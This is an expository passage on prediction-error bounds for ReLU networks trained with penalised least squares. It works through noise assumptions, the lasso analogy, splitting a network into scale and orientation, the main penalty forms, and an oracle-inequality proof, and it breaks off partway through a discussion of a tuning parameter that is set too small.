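# Prediction-error bounds for neural networks fitted by penalised least squares

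## The regression model, the network and the prediction error

A prediction-error bound is a guarantee on how far a fitted model lies from the function that generated its data. For a neural network, it states that the average squared distance between the network and the unknown function is at most some expression in the sample size, the number of weights, the number of layers and the size of the weights. Statisticians have long had such bounds for linear regression. They are harder to prove for networks, because a network's outputs do not depend linearly on its weights and because networks often have more weights than there are observations.

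The central work on the subject is *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks* (Taheri, Xie and Lederer, 2020), which proves a bound for networks fitted by least squares plus a penalty on the weights. Other researchers had reached comparable results by counting parameters, limiting the norms of the weights, or assuming that the unknown function is smooth. All of these bounds use the same few definitions.

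### Data and noise

The data are $n$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers and each response $y_i$ is a single number. The model is

$$y_i = g^*(x_i) + u_i .$$

Here $g^*$ is the unknown data-generating function, which need not be a network, and $u_i$ is noise. The inputs are treated as fixed, so all the randomness comes from the noise.

When the inputs are fixed, the aim is to recover only the values $g^*(x_1), \dots, g^*(x_n)$. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Rigollet and Hütter, 2023) calls this denoising and gives the example of a grainy photograph. Each pixel has a true grey value, the camera records it with an error, and a good method returns a clean picture at those same pixels.

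The noise variables are independent, centred and sub-Gaussian. Centred means that they average zero. Sub-Gaussian means, roughly, that large values are about as rare as they would be under a bell curve, or rarer. The exact condition is that for some number $\sigma^2$, the variance proxy,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{su_i} \le e^{\sigma^2 s^2/2} \quad \text{for every real } s,$$

and it implies that $|u_i|$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. A value beyond $4\sigma$ therefore turns up less than once in a thousand draws. Any centred noise confined to an interval $[a,b]$ qualifies, with $\sigma^2 = (b-a)^2/4$. Laplace noise, whose tails fall only like $e^{-t}$, does not. Taheri and colleagues write the condition differently, with two constants $K$ and $\gamma$, but it describes the same kind of noise.

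The sub-Gaussian condition is useful because it bounds both averages and maxima. The average of $n$ independent sub-Gaussian variables with variance proxy $\sigma^2$ is again sub-Gaussian, with variance proxy $\sigma^2/n$, so its typical size is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of $N$ sub-Gaussian variables with variance proxy $\sigma^2$ is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, even if the variables depend on one another. Increasing $N$ from a thousand to a million raises this bound by about 40 per cent.

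### The network

A feedforward network alternates between multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple nonlinear function:

$$g_\Theta(x) = W^L f^L\big(\cdots W^1 f^1(W^0 x)\big).$$

The matrices $W^0, \dots, W^L$ hold the weights, and $\Theta$ stands for all of them together. The activation functions are $f^1, \dots, f^L$, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which takes each coordinate $t$ to $\max\{0, t\}$. No activation follows the last matrix, so the output can take either sign.

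The depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and the width is the number of units in a layer or the largest such number in the network. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also uses $L$ this way, and reserves "shallow" for networks with one hidden layer. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) instead indexes up to the number of weight matrices, which is $L+1$, so a shallow network there has index 2. Confusing the two conventions matters when depth appears in an exponent.

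The formula has no shifts, the constants that many networks add before each activation. Multiplying the input of a shift-free ReLU network by a non-negative number multiplies the output by the same number, so the network maps zero to zero and cannot represent a non-zero constant function. Taheri and colleagues omit shifts for ease of notation and remark that extra units can often replace them. The simplest replacement is an additional input coordinate that always equals 1.

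The total number of weights, $P$, is the total number of entries in the matrices. Taheri and colleagues illustrate it with a network they call small, which we will use as the running example. It has 100 inputs, 10 hidden layers of 50 units each, and one output.

| Matrices | Size of each | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| $W^0$, from the inputs to the first hidden layer | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |
| $W^1$ to $W^9$, between hidden layers | 50 × 50 | 22,500 |
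| $W^{10}$, from the last hidden layer to the output | 1 × 50 | 50 |
| All | | $P$ = 27,550 |

Anyone with fewer than 27,550 observations has more weights than data.

### Fitting the network

Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the responses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - g_\Theta(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

With a flexible enough model this is a poor guide. Any function that passes through every $y_i$ brings the sum to zero, whatever it does to the noise along the way. Penalised least squares adds a charge for large weights and minimises

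$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - g_\Theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\, h(\Theta),$$

where $h$ measures the size of the weights and the tuning parameter $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the price. A common $h$ is the entry-sum norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

*Statistical Guarantees for Sparse Deep Learning* (Lederer, 2022), like some other papers, does not divide the sum of squares by $n$, so its tuning parameter is $n$ times as large for the same fit. From here on, every $\lambda$ is for the version that divides by $n$.

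### Prediction error and risk

The prediction error of a function $g$ is its mean squared distance from the data-generating function at the observed inputs:

$$\mathrm{err}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(g(x_i) - g^*(x_i)\big)^2 .$$

Taheri and colleagues take the square root of this quantity and then bound its square, which comes to the same thing.

The formula has $g^*(x_i)$ where the least-squares criterion has $y_i$, and the two can disagree completely. Take a network that reproduces every response exactly. Its fit is perfect, with a least-squares criterion of zero, but its prediction error is $\frac1n\sum_i u_i^2$, which is about the variance of the noise. It has copied the grain in the photograph. Now take $g^*$ itself. Its prediction error is zero, while its least-squares criterion is about the variance of the noise. Expanding the square shows how the two quantities relate in general:

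$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)^2 = \mathrm{err}(g) - \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\big(g(x_i) - g^*(x_i)\big) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^2 .$$

The last term does not depend on $g$, so it does not affect the choice of weights. The main difficulty in proving a bound is controlling the middle term. It averages zero for a function chosen before seeing the data, but a fitted network depends on the noise, and fitting favours networks whose outputs correlate with that noise.

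We cannot compute the prediction error on real data because $g^*$ is unknown. A theoretical bound is therefore useful, but for the same reason, testing it requires simulated data or an indirect method.

Machine-learning papers more often study the risk, the expected squared error on a new pair $(x, y)$ from the same distribution as the data:

$$\mathrm{risk}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big(y - g(x)\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathbb{E}\big(g(x) - g^*(x)\big)^2 .$$

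Rigollet and Hütter derive the second equality, where the cross term vanishes because new noise is independent of the fitted function. The risk is therefore never below the variance of the noise, whereas the prediction error can go to zero. The risk also concerns new inputs, so defining it requires a distribution for the inputs, which the prediction error does not need. A network could match $g^*$ at all $n$ observed inputs and be far from it between them, so a bound on the prediction error is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the risk until further assumptions connect the two.

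Papers differ in what they call prediction error, so comparing their rates requires checking which quantity each one bounds. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) uses "squared prediction error" to mean the excess of the risk over its minimum, the second term in the equation above.

### The linear case as a template

With no hidden layers, the network is a linear function, $g(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$. Penalised least squares with the entry-sum norm is then the lasso, a standard method for regression with many variables. The proof of the lasso's prediction-error bound is short, and the proof for networks follows the same steps.

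Suppose that $g^*$ is linear with coefficients $\beta^*$, and write $\|\beta\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The fitted $\hat\beta$ minimises the penalised criterion, so its value there is no larger than the value at $\beta^*$. Substituting the model for $y_i$ and cancelling gives

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat\beta) \le \frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\, x_i^\top(\hat\beta - \beta^*) + \lambda\|\beta^*\|_1 - \lambda\|\hat\beta\|_1 .$$

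The first term on the right is the troublesome middle term from before. It is a sum over coordinates, each coefficient difference multiplied by an average product of the noise with that coordinate. Replacing each of these averages by the largest one in absolute value shows that the whole term is at most

$$z\,\big(\|\hat\beta\|_1 + \|\beta^*\|_1\big), \qquad z = \max_{j}\Big|\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i x_{ij}\Big| .$$

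Lederer and Vogt (2020), in *Estimating the Lasso's Effective Noise*, call $z$ the effective noise. Loosely, it is the largest correlation between the noise and any input coordinate. If $\lambda \ge z$, the penalty on $\hat\beta$ cancels everything that involves $\hat\beta$, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat\beta) \le 2\lambda\|\beta^*\|_1 .$$

So $\lambda$ has to exceed the effective noise, but any excess makes the bound worse. How large is the effective noise? Scale the inputs so that each coordinate has mean square at most 1. Each average in the maximum is then sub-Gaussian with typical size $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, and there are $d$ of them. The chance that at least one exceeds a threshold is at most $d$ times the chance for a single one, and because that single chance falls so steeply, a slightly higher threshold absorbs the factor $d$. Rigollet and Hütter carry the constants through.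 With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat\beta) \le 4\sigma\|\beta^*\|_1\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

which is of order $\|\beta^*\|_1\sqrt{\log d / n}$.

For example, let $\sigma = 1$, $\|\beta^*\|_1 = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Always predicting zero has an error of at most 1 under this scaling. With 100 coefficients, the lasso bound is about 0.23. With 27,550 coefficients, the number of weights in the running example, it is about 0.28, so a 275-fold increase in the number of coefficients raises the bound by about a quarter.

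Plain least squares has expected prediction error $\sigma^2 r/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $r$ is the number of linearly independent input coordinates. With 100 coefficients that is 0.01, far below the lasso's 0.23. With 27,550 coefficients $r$ can reach $n$, in which case the fit passes through every response and the error is 1, no better than predicting zero. The penalised bound is therefore not always better. Rigollet and Hütter put the changeover at $r$ around $\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, for least squares restricted to coefficients with $\|\beta\|_1 \le 1$. Networks are usually well beyond that point, and Taheri and colleagues object to the older guarantees for unpenalised networks because those guarantees grow linearly in $P$.

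Halving the lasso bound takes four times as much data. Rigollet and Hütter also prove a bound of order $k\sigma^2\log(d)/n$, which halves when the data double. This faster bound requires two conditions that the first does not: at most $k$ coefficients differ from zero, and the input coordinates are nearly uncorrelated.

### The parts of a bound

For networks, Taheri and colleagues replace the maximum over $d$ coordinates by a maximum over all networks whose weights lie in a fixed unit ball. Their general result is that if $\lambda$ exceeds this new effective noise with probability $1-t$, then with at least that probability

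$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g) \le \inf_{\kappa,\,\Omega}\big\{\mathrm{err}(\kappa g_\Omega) + 2\lambda\kappa\big\},$$

where $g_\Omega$ is a network from the unit ball and $\kappa \ge 0$ is a number that carries its size.

The term $\mathrm{err}(\kappa g_\Omega)$ is the approximation error, which measures how well some network could match $g^*$ if there were no noise. More data does not reduce it for a given network. It did not appear in the lasso bound because that bound assumed $g^*$ to be linear.

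The number $\kappa$ replaces $\|\beta^*\|_1$ and is a norm of the target or of a network close to it. The choice of norm differs between papers. Lederer's bound uses the entry-sum norm of the last layer, with the other layers constrained to norm at most 1. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) uses a path norm, which sums products of weights along the paths from input to output, and a separate term for the complexity of the class. In all of these bounds, a single comparison network must have both a small approximation error and a small norm, so a network that matches $g^*$ perfectly does not help if its weights are very large.

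The factors in $n$, $P$ and $L$ enter through $\lambda$. For ReLU networks and the entry-sum norm, and for $n$ large enough, Taheri and colleagues show that it suffices to take

$$\lambda = a\left(\frac{2}{L}\right)^{L}\|x\|_n\,\sqrt{L\log(2P)}\;\frac{\log(2n)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\|x\|_n$ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs and $a$ is a constant that depends only on the noise and has no stated value. The $1/\sqrt n$ and the square root of a logarithm are familiar from the lasso, with $P$ in place of $d$. The factor $(2/L)^L$ is new, and it shrinks very fast as layers are added. It would be a mistake to read it alone, because the $\kappa$ that a given function requires also changes with $L$.

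## Choosing the penalty and separating a network's scale from its shape

The lasso proof works because the noise term and the penalty grow at the same rate. Doubling every coefficient doubles both, so a single $\lambda$ above the effective noise is enough for coefficients of any size. In a network with a penalty on the sum of all its weights, the two grow at different rates. The network applies $L+1$ matrices in sequence, so doubling all of them multiplies the output, and with it the noise term, by $2^{L+1}$, while the entry-sum norm only doubles. In the running example, which has eleven matrices, the noise term grows 2,048-fold. For any $\lambda$, the noise term can therefore exceed the penalty once the weights are large enough.

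Taheri and colleagues say only that such estimators are difficult to analyse statistically. The plain penalty may still work well, since enormous outputs would also increase the squared error. But the proof fails at the step where the penalty cancels the noise term. Rewriting the network using a property of ReLU makes that step valid again.

### One function, many weight settings

The ReLU is non-negatively homogeneous, meaning that $\max\{0, ct\} = c\max\{0,t\}$ for every $c \ge 0$. We can therefore multiply all the weights entering a hidden unit by some $c > 0$ and divide all the weights leaving it by $c$ without changing the network's function. We can also do this to a whole layer at once.

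Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units, and the weights

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the hidden units receive 7 and 2, and the output is $7 - 2 = 5$. If we halve $W^0$ and double $W^1$, the hidden units receive 3.5 and 1, and the output is still $2 \times 3.5 - 2 \times 1 = 5$. The output is also unchanged at every other input.

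| Weights | Entry-sum of first matrix | Entry-sum of last matrix | Sum | Product | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| First matrix ÷ 2, last × 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| First matrix ÷ 8, last × 8 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 5 |

A penalty on the sum therefore takes three different values for the same function. The norm product $\pi$, which multiplies the layers' entry-sum norms, stays at 16 when we rescale whole layers. Rescaling individual units by different factors can change $\pi$, but in this small network it never brings $\pi$ below 16.

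Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that any sufficiently smooth map of the whole weight space that preserves the function combines positive rescaling with reordering. Each hidden unit contributes one free scaling factor, so the running example has 500. Tanh networks have far less freedom. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that, under known conditions, a tanh network's function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips.

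### Splitting a network into scale and orientation

Taheri and colleagues use this freedom to express the size of a network as a single number. They show that every ReLU network $g_\Theta$ can be written as $\kappa g_\Omega$, the form used in their bound, and they call $\kappa$ the scale and $\Omega$ the orientation. We prove this for the unit ball of the entry-sum norm, the set of all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

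If one of the matrices is zero, the network is the zero function and we can take $\kappa = 0$. Otherwise, let $s$ be the entry-sum norm of all the weights together. Set $\kappa = s^{L+1}$ and divide each of the $L+1$ matrices by $s = \kappa^{1/(L+1)}$. The resulting weights $\Omega$ have entry-sum norm 1, so they lie in the unit ball.

It remains to follow the factor $1/s$ through the network:

1. The first matrix now produces $W^0x/s$ instead of $W^0x$.
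2. The activation passes the factor $1/s$ through.
3. The next matrix contributes a second factor, which makes $1/s^2$, and the next activation passes that through as well.
4. After all $L+1$ matrices the output has the factor $1/s^{L+1} = 1/\kappa$.

Hence $g_\Omega(x) = g_\Theta(x)/\kappa$ for every input $x$, as claimed. Conversely, multiplying every matrix of $\Omega$ by $\kappa^{1/(L+1)}$ turns any pair of scale $\kappa$ and orientation $\Omega$ back into an ordinary network. The two descriptions therefore cover exactly the same functions.

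In the small network above, $s = 10$ and there are two matrices, so $\kappa = 100$. The orientation outputs 0.05 at the input $(2,1)$, so the network outputs $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. The version with entry-sums 4 and 4 has $s = 8$ and $\kappa = 64$. The scale therefore depends on which weights represent the function, and balanced weights give a smaller scale.

The argument works for any measure of size $h$ that is zero only when all weights are zero and that scales as the $k$-th power of the weights. Then $\kappa = h(\Theta)^{(L+1)/k}$. The entry-sum norm has $k = 1$ and the sum of squared weights has $k = 2$.

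Taheri and colleagues present this equivalence as a known fact. Their contribution is to fit the network in the new form:

$$(\hat\kappa, \hat\Omega) \in \arg\min_{\kappa \ge 0,\; h(\Omega) \le 1} \left\{ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - \kappa g_\Omega(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\kappa \right\}.$$

The penalty now applies only to the scale $\kappa$. A candidate network's noise term, $\kappa \cdot \frac2n\sum_i u_i g_\Omega(x_i)$, is proportional to $\kappa$, as is the penalty. If $\lambda$ is above the effective noise, the penalty is therefore at least as large as the noise term at every scale, as in the lasso. The measure $h$ determines the shape of the ball, and so the kind of regularisation. The radius is always 1, so $\lambda$ remains the only tuning parameter.

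Many pairs $(\kappa, \Omega)$ can still give the same function, which is harmless because the guarantee holds for every minimiser. The estimator also makes sense for activations such as tanh, but the networks $\kappa g_\Omega$ may then represent different functions from the original networks.

Taheri and colleagues mention that the ball can also be defined by the largest entry-sum norm of any single layer instead of the total. Each layer may then have norm up to 1, and the smallest scale for a function is its smallest norm product. They describe the proofs and results as virtually the same, though this choice changes how $\lambda$ depends on depth.

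### Three forms without a separate scale

Lederer, one of the three authors, later called the scale parameter "arguably unnatural". His 2022 paper removes it by letting the last matrix carry the scale. Lederer minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - g_\Theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \|W^L\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W^0\|_1, \dots, \|W^{L-1}\|_1 \le 1,$$

where $\|W\|_1$ is the entry-sum norm of a matrix. The output is linear in the last matrix, so the noise term and the penalty again grow together. The constraint excludes no function, because we can shrink any inner layer to norm 1 and enlarge the last one to compensate. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same normalisation, with the output layer absorbing the norms of the hidden layers.

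This is an advantage over theories that limit the total size of the network in advance. Analysts rarely know a suitable limit, and one that is too small excludes the functions they need. Here the limit on the inner layers is always 1, and $\lambda$ alone controls the complexity.

Lederer lists two unconstrained alternatives. One penalises the product of the layers' norms, $\lambda\prod_l \|W^l\|_1$, and the other penalises their sum, $\lambda\sum_l\|W^l\|_1$. The sum is the ordinary penalty on all weights from the start of this section.

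Lederer shows how the last-layer penalty and the sum distribute the norms over the layers, assuming homogeneous activations, a positive $\lambda$, and data for which setting all weights to zero is not optimal. With the last-layer penalty, every inner layer of every solution has norm 1. If an inner layer had norm 0.5, we could double it and halve the last layer, which would lower the penalty without changing the fit.

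With the sum, Lederer states that at least one solution has equal norms in all layers. His proof rescales each layer to the arithmetic mean of the norms, but this changes the function. In the small network the arithmetic mean is 5, and two layers of norm 5 have product 25 instead of 16. The right target is the geometric mean, which is 4. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, had already carried out this step. The sum of $L+1$ positive numbers is at least $L+1$ times their geometric mean, with equality only when all of them are equal, so

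$$\sum_{l=0}^L \|W^l\|_1 \ge (L+1)\,\pi^{1/(L+1)} .$$

Rescaling every layer to have the geometric mean of the layer norms attains the lower limit and preserves the function. Any network with unequal layer norms could therefore be improved, so Lederer's conclusion holds for all solutions, not just one.

The product penalty does not determine how the norm is distributed across layers, since we can shift norm between them without changing the penalty. By the same inequality, the smallest $\kappa$ the scale estimator can use for a function is $(L+1)^{L+1}$ times the function's smallest norm product, and each layer of $\Omega$ then has norm $1/(L+1)$. The following table compares the four forms and gives the penalty on the small network's function under each when $\lambda = 1$.

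| Penalty | Constraint | Layer norms at a solution | Price of a function with smallest norm product $\pi$ | Example, $\pi$ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale $\kappa$ (Taheri and colleagues) | All weights together have norm at most 1 | $1/(L+1)$ each | $(L+1)^{L+1}\pi$ | 64 |
| Last layer (Lederer) | Each inner layer has norm at most 1 | Inner layers 1, last layer $\pi$ | $\pi$ | 16 |
| Product of layer norms | None | Any distribution | $\pi$ | 16 |
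| Sum of layer norms | None | All equal | $(L+1)\pi^{1/(L+1)}$ | 8 |

The last-layer and product forms fit the same functions at the same $\lambda$. The scale form also fits these functions once we divide its $\lambda$ by $(L+1)^{L+1}$. That factor is 4 in the small network but about $3 \times 10^{11}$ in the running example, so values of $\lambda$ or $\kappa$ from different papers can't be compared without checking the normalisation.

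Lederer calls the differences among his three forms small, and notes that his theory carries over to the product with almost no changes. "Small" needs qualifying for the sum form, because its penalty grows much more slowly with the norm product. All four forms rank functions in the same order, from small norm product to large, so every solution of the sum form fits the data as well as possible among networks whose norm product is no larger than its own. But in the running example, multiplying a function's norm product by 2,048 multiplies the penalty by 2,048 in the first three forms and only by two in the sum form. The proof needs a penalty proportional to the size of the function, and the sum form's penalty is not.

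### Sparse connections and sparse units

Besides limiting the size of the weights, the entry-sum norm tends to set many of them to exactly zero, as the lasso penalty does. Lederer calls the result connection sparsity, meaning that few connections between units remain active. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active connections.

Node sparsity means instead that few units remain active. To encourage it, one treats all the weights leaving a unit as a group and adds up the Euclidean lengths of the groups:

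$$\|W\|_{2,1} = \sum_k \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ik}^2}\,,$$

where column $k$ of $W$ holds the weights leaving unit $k$. Suppose that a unit has two outgoing weights, 3 and 4. Its entry-sum norm is 7 and its group norm is 5. Setting the weight 3 to zero saves 3 under the entry-sum norm but only 1 under the group norm, whereas setting both to zero saves the full 5. The group norm thus gives little reward for removing single connections and a large one for removing the whole unit.

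Lederer's node-sparse estimator has the same form as his connection-sparse one, except that this norm replaces the entry-sum norm in both the constraint on the inner layers and the penalty on the last layer. When the network has a single output, each group in the last matrix contains one weight, so the two penalties are equal and the estimators differ only in the constraint on the inner layers.

Node sparsity is a weaker assumption than connection sparsity, because the remaining units may be densely connected. However, Lederer's bound for node sparsity grows with the square root of the width, while the bound for connection sparsity grows only logarithmically. Connection sparsity can also deactivate a unit if it happens to remove all of that unit's connections.

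A more direct way to obtain a sparse network is to limit the number of nonzero weights, as Johannes Schmidt-Hieber does in his theory of sparse networks. Taheri and colleagues object that this combinatorial constraint makes the estimator infeasible in practice. In the running example, there are about $10^{286}$ ways to choose the positions of 100 nonzero weights. Gradient methods do not help with the choice, because the count stays constant when a nonzero weight changes slightly and jumps when the weight reaches zero. The entry-sum norm, by contrast, falls steadily as a weight shrinks. The count also does not limit the size of the weights, so Schmidt-Hieber's theory needs a separate bound on it.

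### Which forms resemble practice

In practice, people mostly penalise sums over all the weights, either of their absolute values (the ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty) or of their squares (weight decay). *Path-SGD* (2015) describes weight decay as probably the most common regulariser. The scale parameter, the norm-one inner layers and the norm product are mainly analytical devices. Lederer acknowledges this and says he aims to reproduce practical methods in theory, not to promote new ones.

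For networks with one hidden layer, weight decay is close to Lederer's separation of scale from shape. Let $a$ be the Euclidean length of the weights entering a hidden unit and $b$ the absolute value of the weight leaving it. The weight-decay penalty for the unit is $a^2 + b^2$, which is at least $2ab$, and rescaling the unit until $a = b$ attains that minimum. Rescaling preserves the product $ab$, so if the unit is rescaled again until $a = 1$, the minimum equals twice the absolute value of the outgoing weight. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that weight decay on such a network is equivalent to an $\ell_1$ penalty on the last layer, with the weights entering each hidden unit constrained to have length one. Lederer's form instead constrains the layer's entry-sum. In the small network, the weight-decay penalty is 20 for the original weights and about 12 after balancing.

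*PathProx* (2022) extends the link to deeper networks, where weight decay has the same solutions as a penalty built from products of the lengths of units' incoming and outgoing weights. These products have kinks at zero, as the group norm does, so weight decay may switch off whole units even though a sum of squares is smooth at zero. *PathProx* also imposes the unit-length constraint in a training algorithm, which shows that the constraint can be used in practice.

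Neyshabur and colleagues report, from what they call anecdotal experience, that the sum and the product behave quite differently during optimisation, even though their optimal solutions are equivalent.

*Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) argues that weight decay is ineffective in deep networks, because shifting scale between layers dampens the penalty on complex functions. In the running example, the function can indeed become 2,048 times as large while the weight decay penalty only quadruples. But "ineffective" is too strong, because once the layers are balanced, a larger product of layer norms still means a larger penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ can offset the penalty's slow growth over any limited range. The argument does explain why a bound for a penalty on the product does not transfer directly to weight decay. Some researchers penalise a product instead.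 For example, *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* penalises a product of spectral norms.

Weight decay has a different function in large language models. Their normalisation layers reset the size of the signals passing through them, so multiplying many of the weight matrices by a constant leaves the loss roughly the same. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, point out that penalising the size of such a matrix therefore cannot be the main reason weight decay helps. They argue that it helps by controlling how fast the matrix's direction changes during training.

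The Hyperball training method fixes the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and trains only the matrix's direction, while adjustable factors in the normalisation layers can absorb the scale. On models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, its best version reached a given loss with a 20 to 30 per cent speedup, measured in training data. Hyperball closely resembles splitting a network into scale and orientation, but it does not penalise the scale, and its purpose is faster training. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduced part of its behaviour by matching effective learning rates alone. The speedup is therefore no evidence for the statistical benefit that Taheri and colleagues derive from penalising $\kappa$.

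## Deriving the bound from the minimiser and the effective noise

In the scale form of the estimator, the noise term and the penalty are both proportional to $\kappa$. A short proof turns this into a guarantee. It uses only elementary algebra, because all the probability enters through a single random number, the effective noise:

$$z = \sup_{h(\Omega)\le 1}\left|\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\, g_\Omega(x_i)\right| .$$

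With no hidden layers and the entry-sum norm, this is the lasso's effective noise.

Since $z$ depends on the noise, no fixed $\lambda$ need exceed it every time. Taheri and colleagues therefore work with its quantile $\lambda_t$, the smallest number that $z$ stays at or below with probability at least $1-t$. In these terms, the guarantee to prove is that if $\lambda \ge \lambda_t$, then with probability at least $1-t$

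$$\mathrm{err}(\hat\kappa g_{\hat\Omega}) \le \inf_{\kappa\ge0,\;h(\Omega)\le1}\big\{\mathrm{err}(\kappa g_\Omega) + 2\lambda\kappa\big\}.$$

Statisticians call such a result an oracle inequality. An oracle who knew $g^*$ could pick the network that best balances approximation error and scale, and the estimator does as well as that network up to the term $2\lambda\kappa$.

### The proof

Let $\hat g = \hat\kappa g_{\hat\Omega}$ be the fitted network and $\kappa g_\Omega$ any competitor, with $\kappa\ge0$ and $\Omega$ in the unit ball.

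**Compare the objectives.** The fitted network minimises the penalised criterion, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\hat g(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\hat\kappa \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\kappa g_\Omega(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\kappa .$$

**Substitute the model and expand.** Replace each $y_i$ by $g^*(x_i)+u_i$ and multiply out the squares. The terms $u_i^2$ and $2u_ig^*(x_i)$ appear on both sides and cancel. Rearranging the rest gives the basic inequality:

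$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)\le \mathrm{err}(\kappa g_\Omega)+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\hat g(x_i)-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,\kappa g_\Omega(x_i)+\lambda\kappa-\lambda\hat\kappa .$$

**Bound the noise terms.** The scale factors out of the first sum, which leaves $\hat\kappa$ times an average of the kind that defines $z$. The first noise term is therefore at most $\hat\kappa z$, even though $\hat\Omega$ depends on the noise. By the same reasoning the competitor's noise term is at most $\kappa z$. Collecting terms gives

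$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)\le \mathrm{err}(\kappa g_\Omega)+(\lambda+z)\,\kappa+(z-\lambda)\,\hat\kappa .$$

**Cancelling against the penalty.** With probability at least $1-t$, we have $z\le\lambda$. In that case, the term with $\hat\kappa$ is at most zero, so we can drop it, and $\lambda+z$ is at most $2\lambda$.

The event $z\le\lambda$ does not depend on the competitor, so when it occurs, the inequality holds for all competitors at once. Taking the infimum over competitors completes the proof.

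These steps don't require the noise to be independent or sub-Gaussian, or the activations to be ReLU. We need those assumptions only to determine how large $\lambda_t$ is. Width and depth also affect how much the bound increases per unit of scale only through $\lambda_t$.

Lederer applies the same argument to his estimator, which penalises the last matrix. The noise term is then at most $\|W^L\|_1$ times a different effective noise, based on the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the penalty term in the bound becomes $2\lambda\|W^L\|_1$. He notes that any other norm of the last matrix would work if the effective noise used the matching dual norm. His version also covers networks with several outputs.

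The factor 2 in the bound's penalty term, $2\lambda\kappa$, is partly a convenience. For a competitor fixed in advance, the noise term averages zero and is usually much smaller than $\kappa z$, so the penalty term is closer to $\lambda\kappa$. In linear regression the penalised criterion is convex, and *Oracle Inequalities for High-dimensional Prediction* (Lederer, Yu and Gaynanova, 2016) uses this convexity to prove a bound of $\lambda\|\beta^*\|_1$ when $\lambda$ equals the effective noise, which is half the lasso bound derived earlier. A network's criterion is generally not convex in its weights, so the argument does not carry over directly.

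### When the target is itself a network

Suppose that some network $\kappa_*g_{\Omega_*}$ agrees with $g^*$ at the $n$ observed inputs. Its approximation error is zero, and choosing it as the competitor gives

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)\le 2\lambda\kappa_* .$$

The two functions may differ everywhere else. If several weight settings reproduce $g^*$, the one with the smallest scale gives the best bound. For the small two-layer network of the previous section, the original weights have scale 100 and the balanced weights have scale 64, so using the balanced weights lowers the bound from $200\lambda$ to $128\lambda$.

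Taking $\kappa=0$ gives the zero function, which has zero penalty, so the infimum is at most $\frac1n\sum_i g^*(x_i)^2$, the error of always predicting zero. The simplified bound $2\lambda\kappa_*$ can exceed this error, which makes it vacuous. The guarantee is informative only if some network has $\mathrm{err}(\kappa g_\Omega)+2\lambda\kappa$ below the error of the zero function.

The proof also limits the size of the fitted network if we double the tuning parameter. When $z\le\lambda/2$ and the competitor has no approximation error, the inequality before the cancellation becomes

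$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)+\tfrac12\lambda\hat\kappa\le\tfrac32\lambda\kappa_* ,$$

and hence $\hat\kappa\le3\kappa_*$. Taheri and colleagues use this fact later to carry their bound to new inputs.

### A tuning parameter that is too small or too large

If $\lambda<z$, the cancellation fails because the term $(z-\lambda)\hat\kappa$ is positive. The argument gives no upper bound on $\hat\kappa$, which depends on the noise.

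Pure noise shows that this is a real failure and not just a weakness of the proof. Let $g^*=0$, so that $y_i=u_i$. Moving from the zero function to $\kappa g_\Omega$ changes the penalised criterion by

$$\kappa\left(\lambda-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n u_ig_\Omega(x_i)\right)+\frac{\kappa^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_\Omega(x_i)^2 .$$

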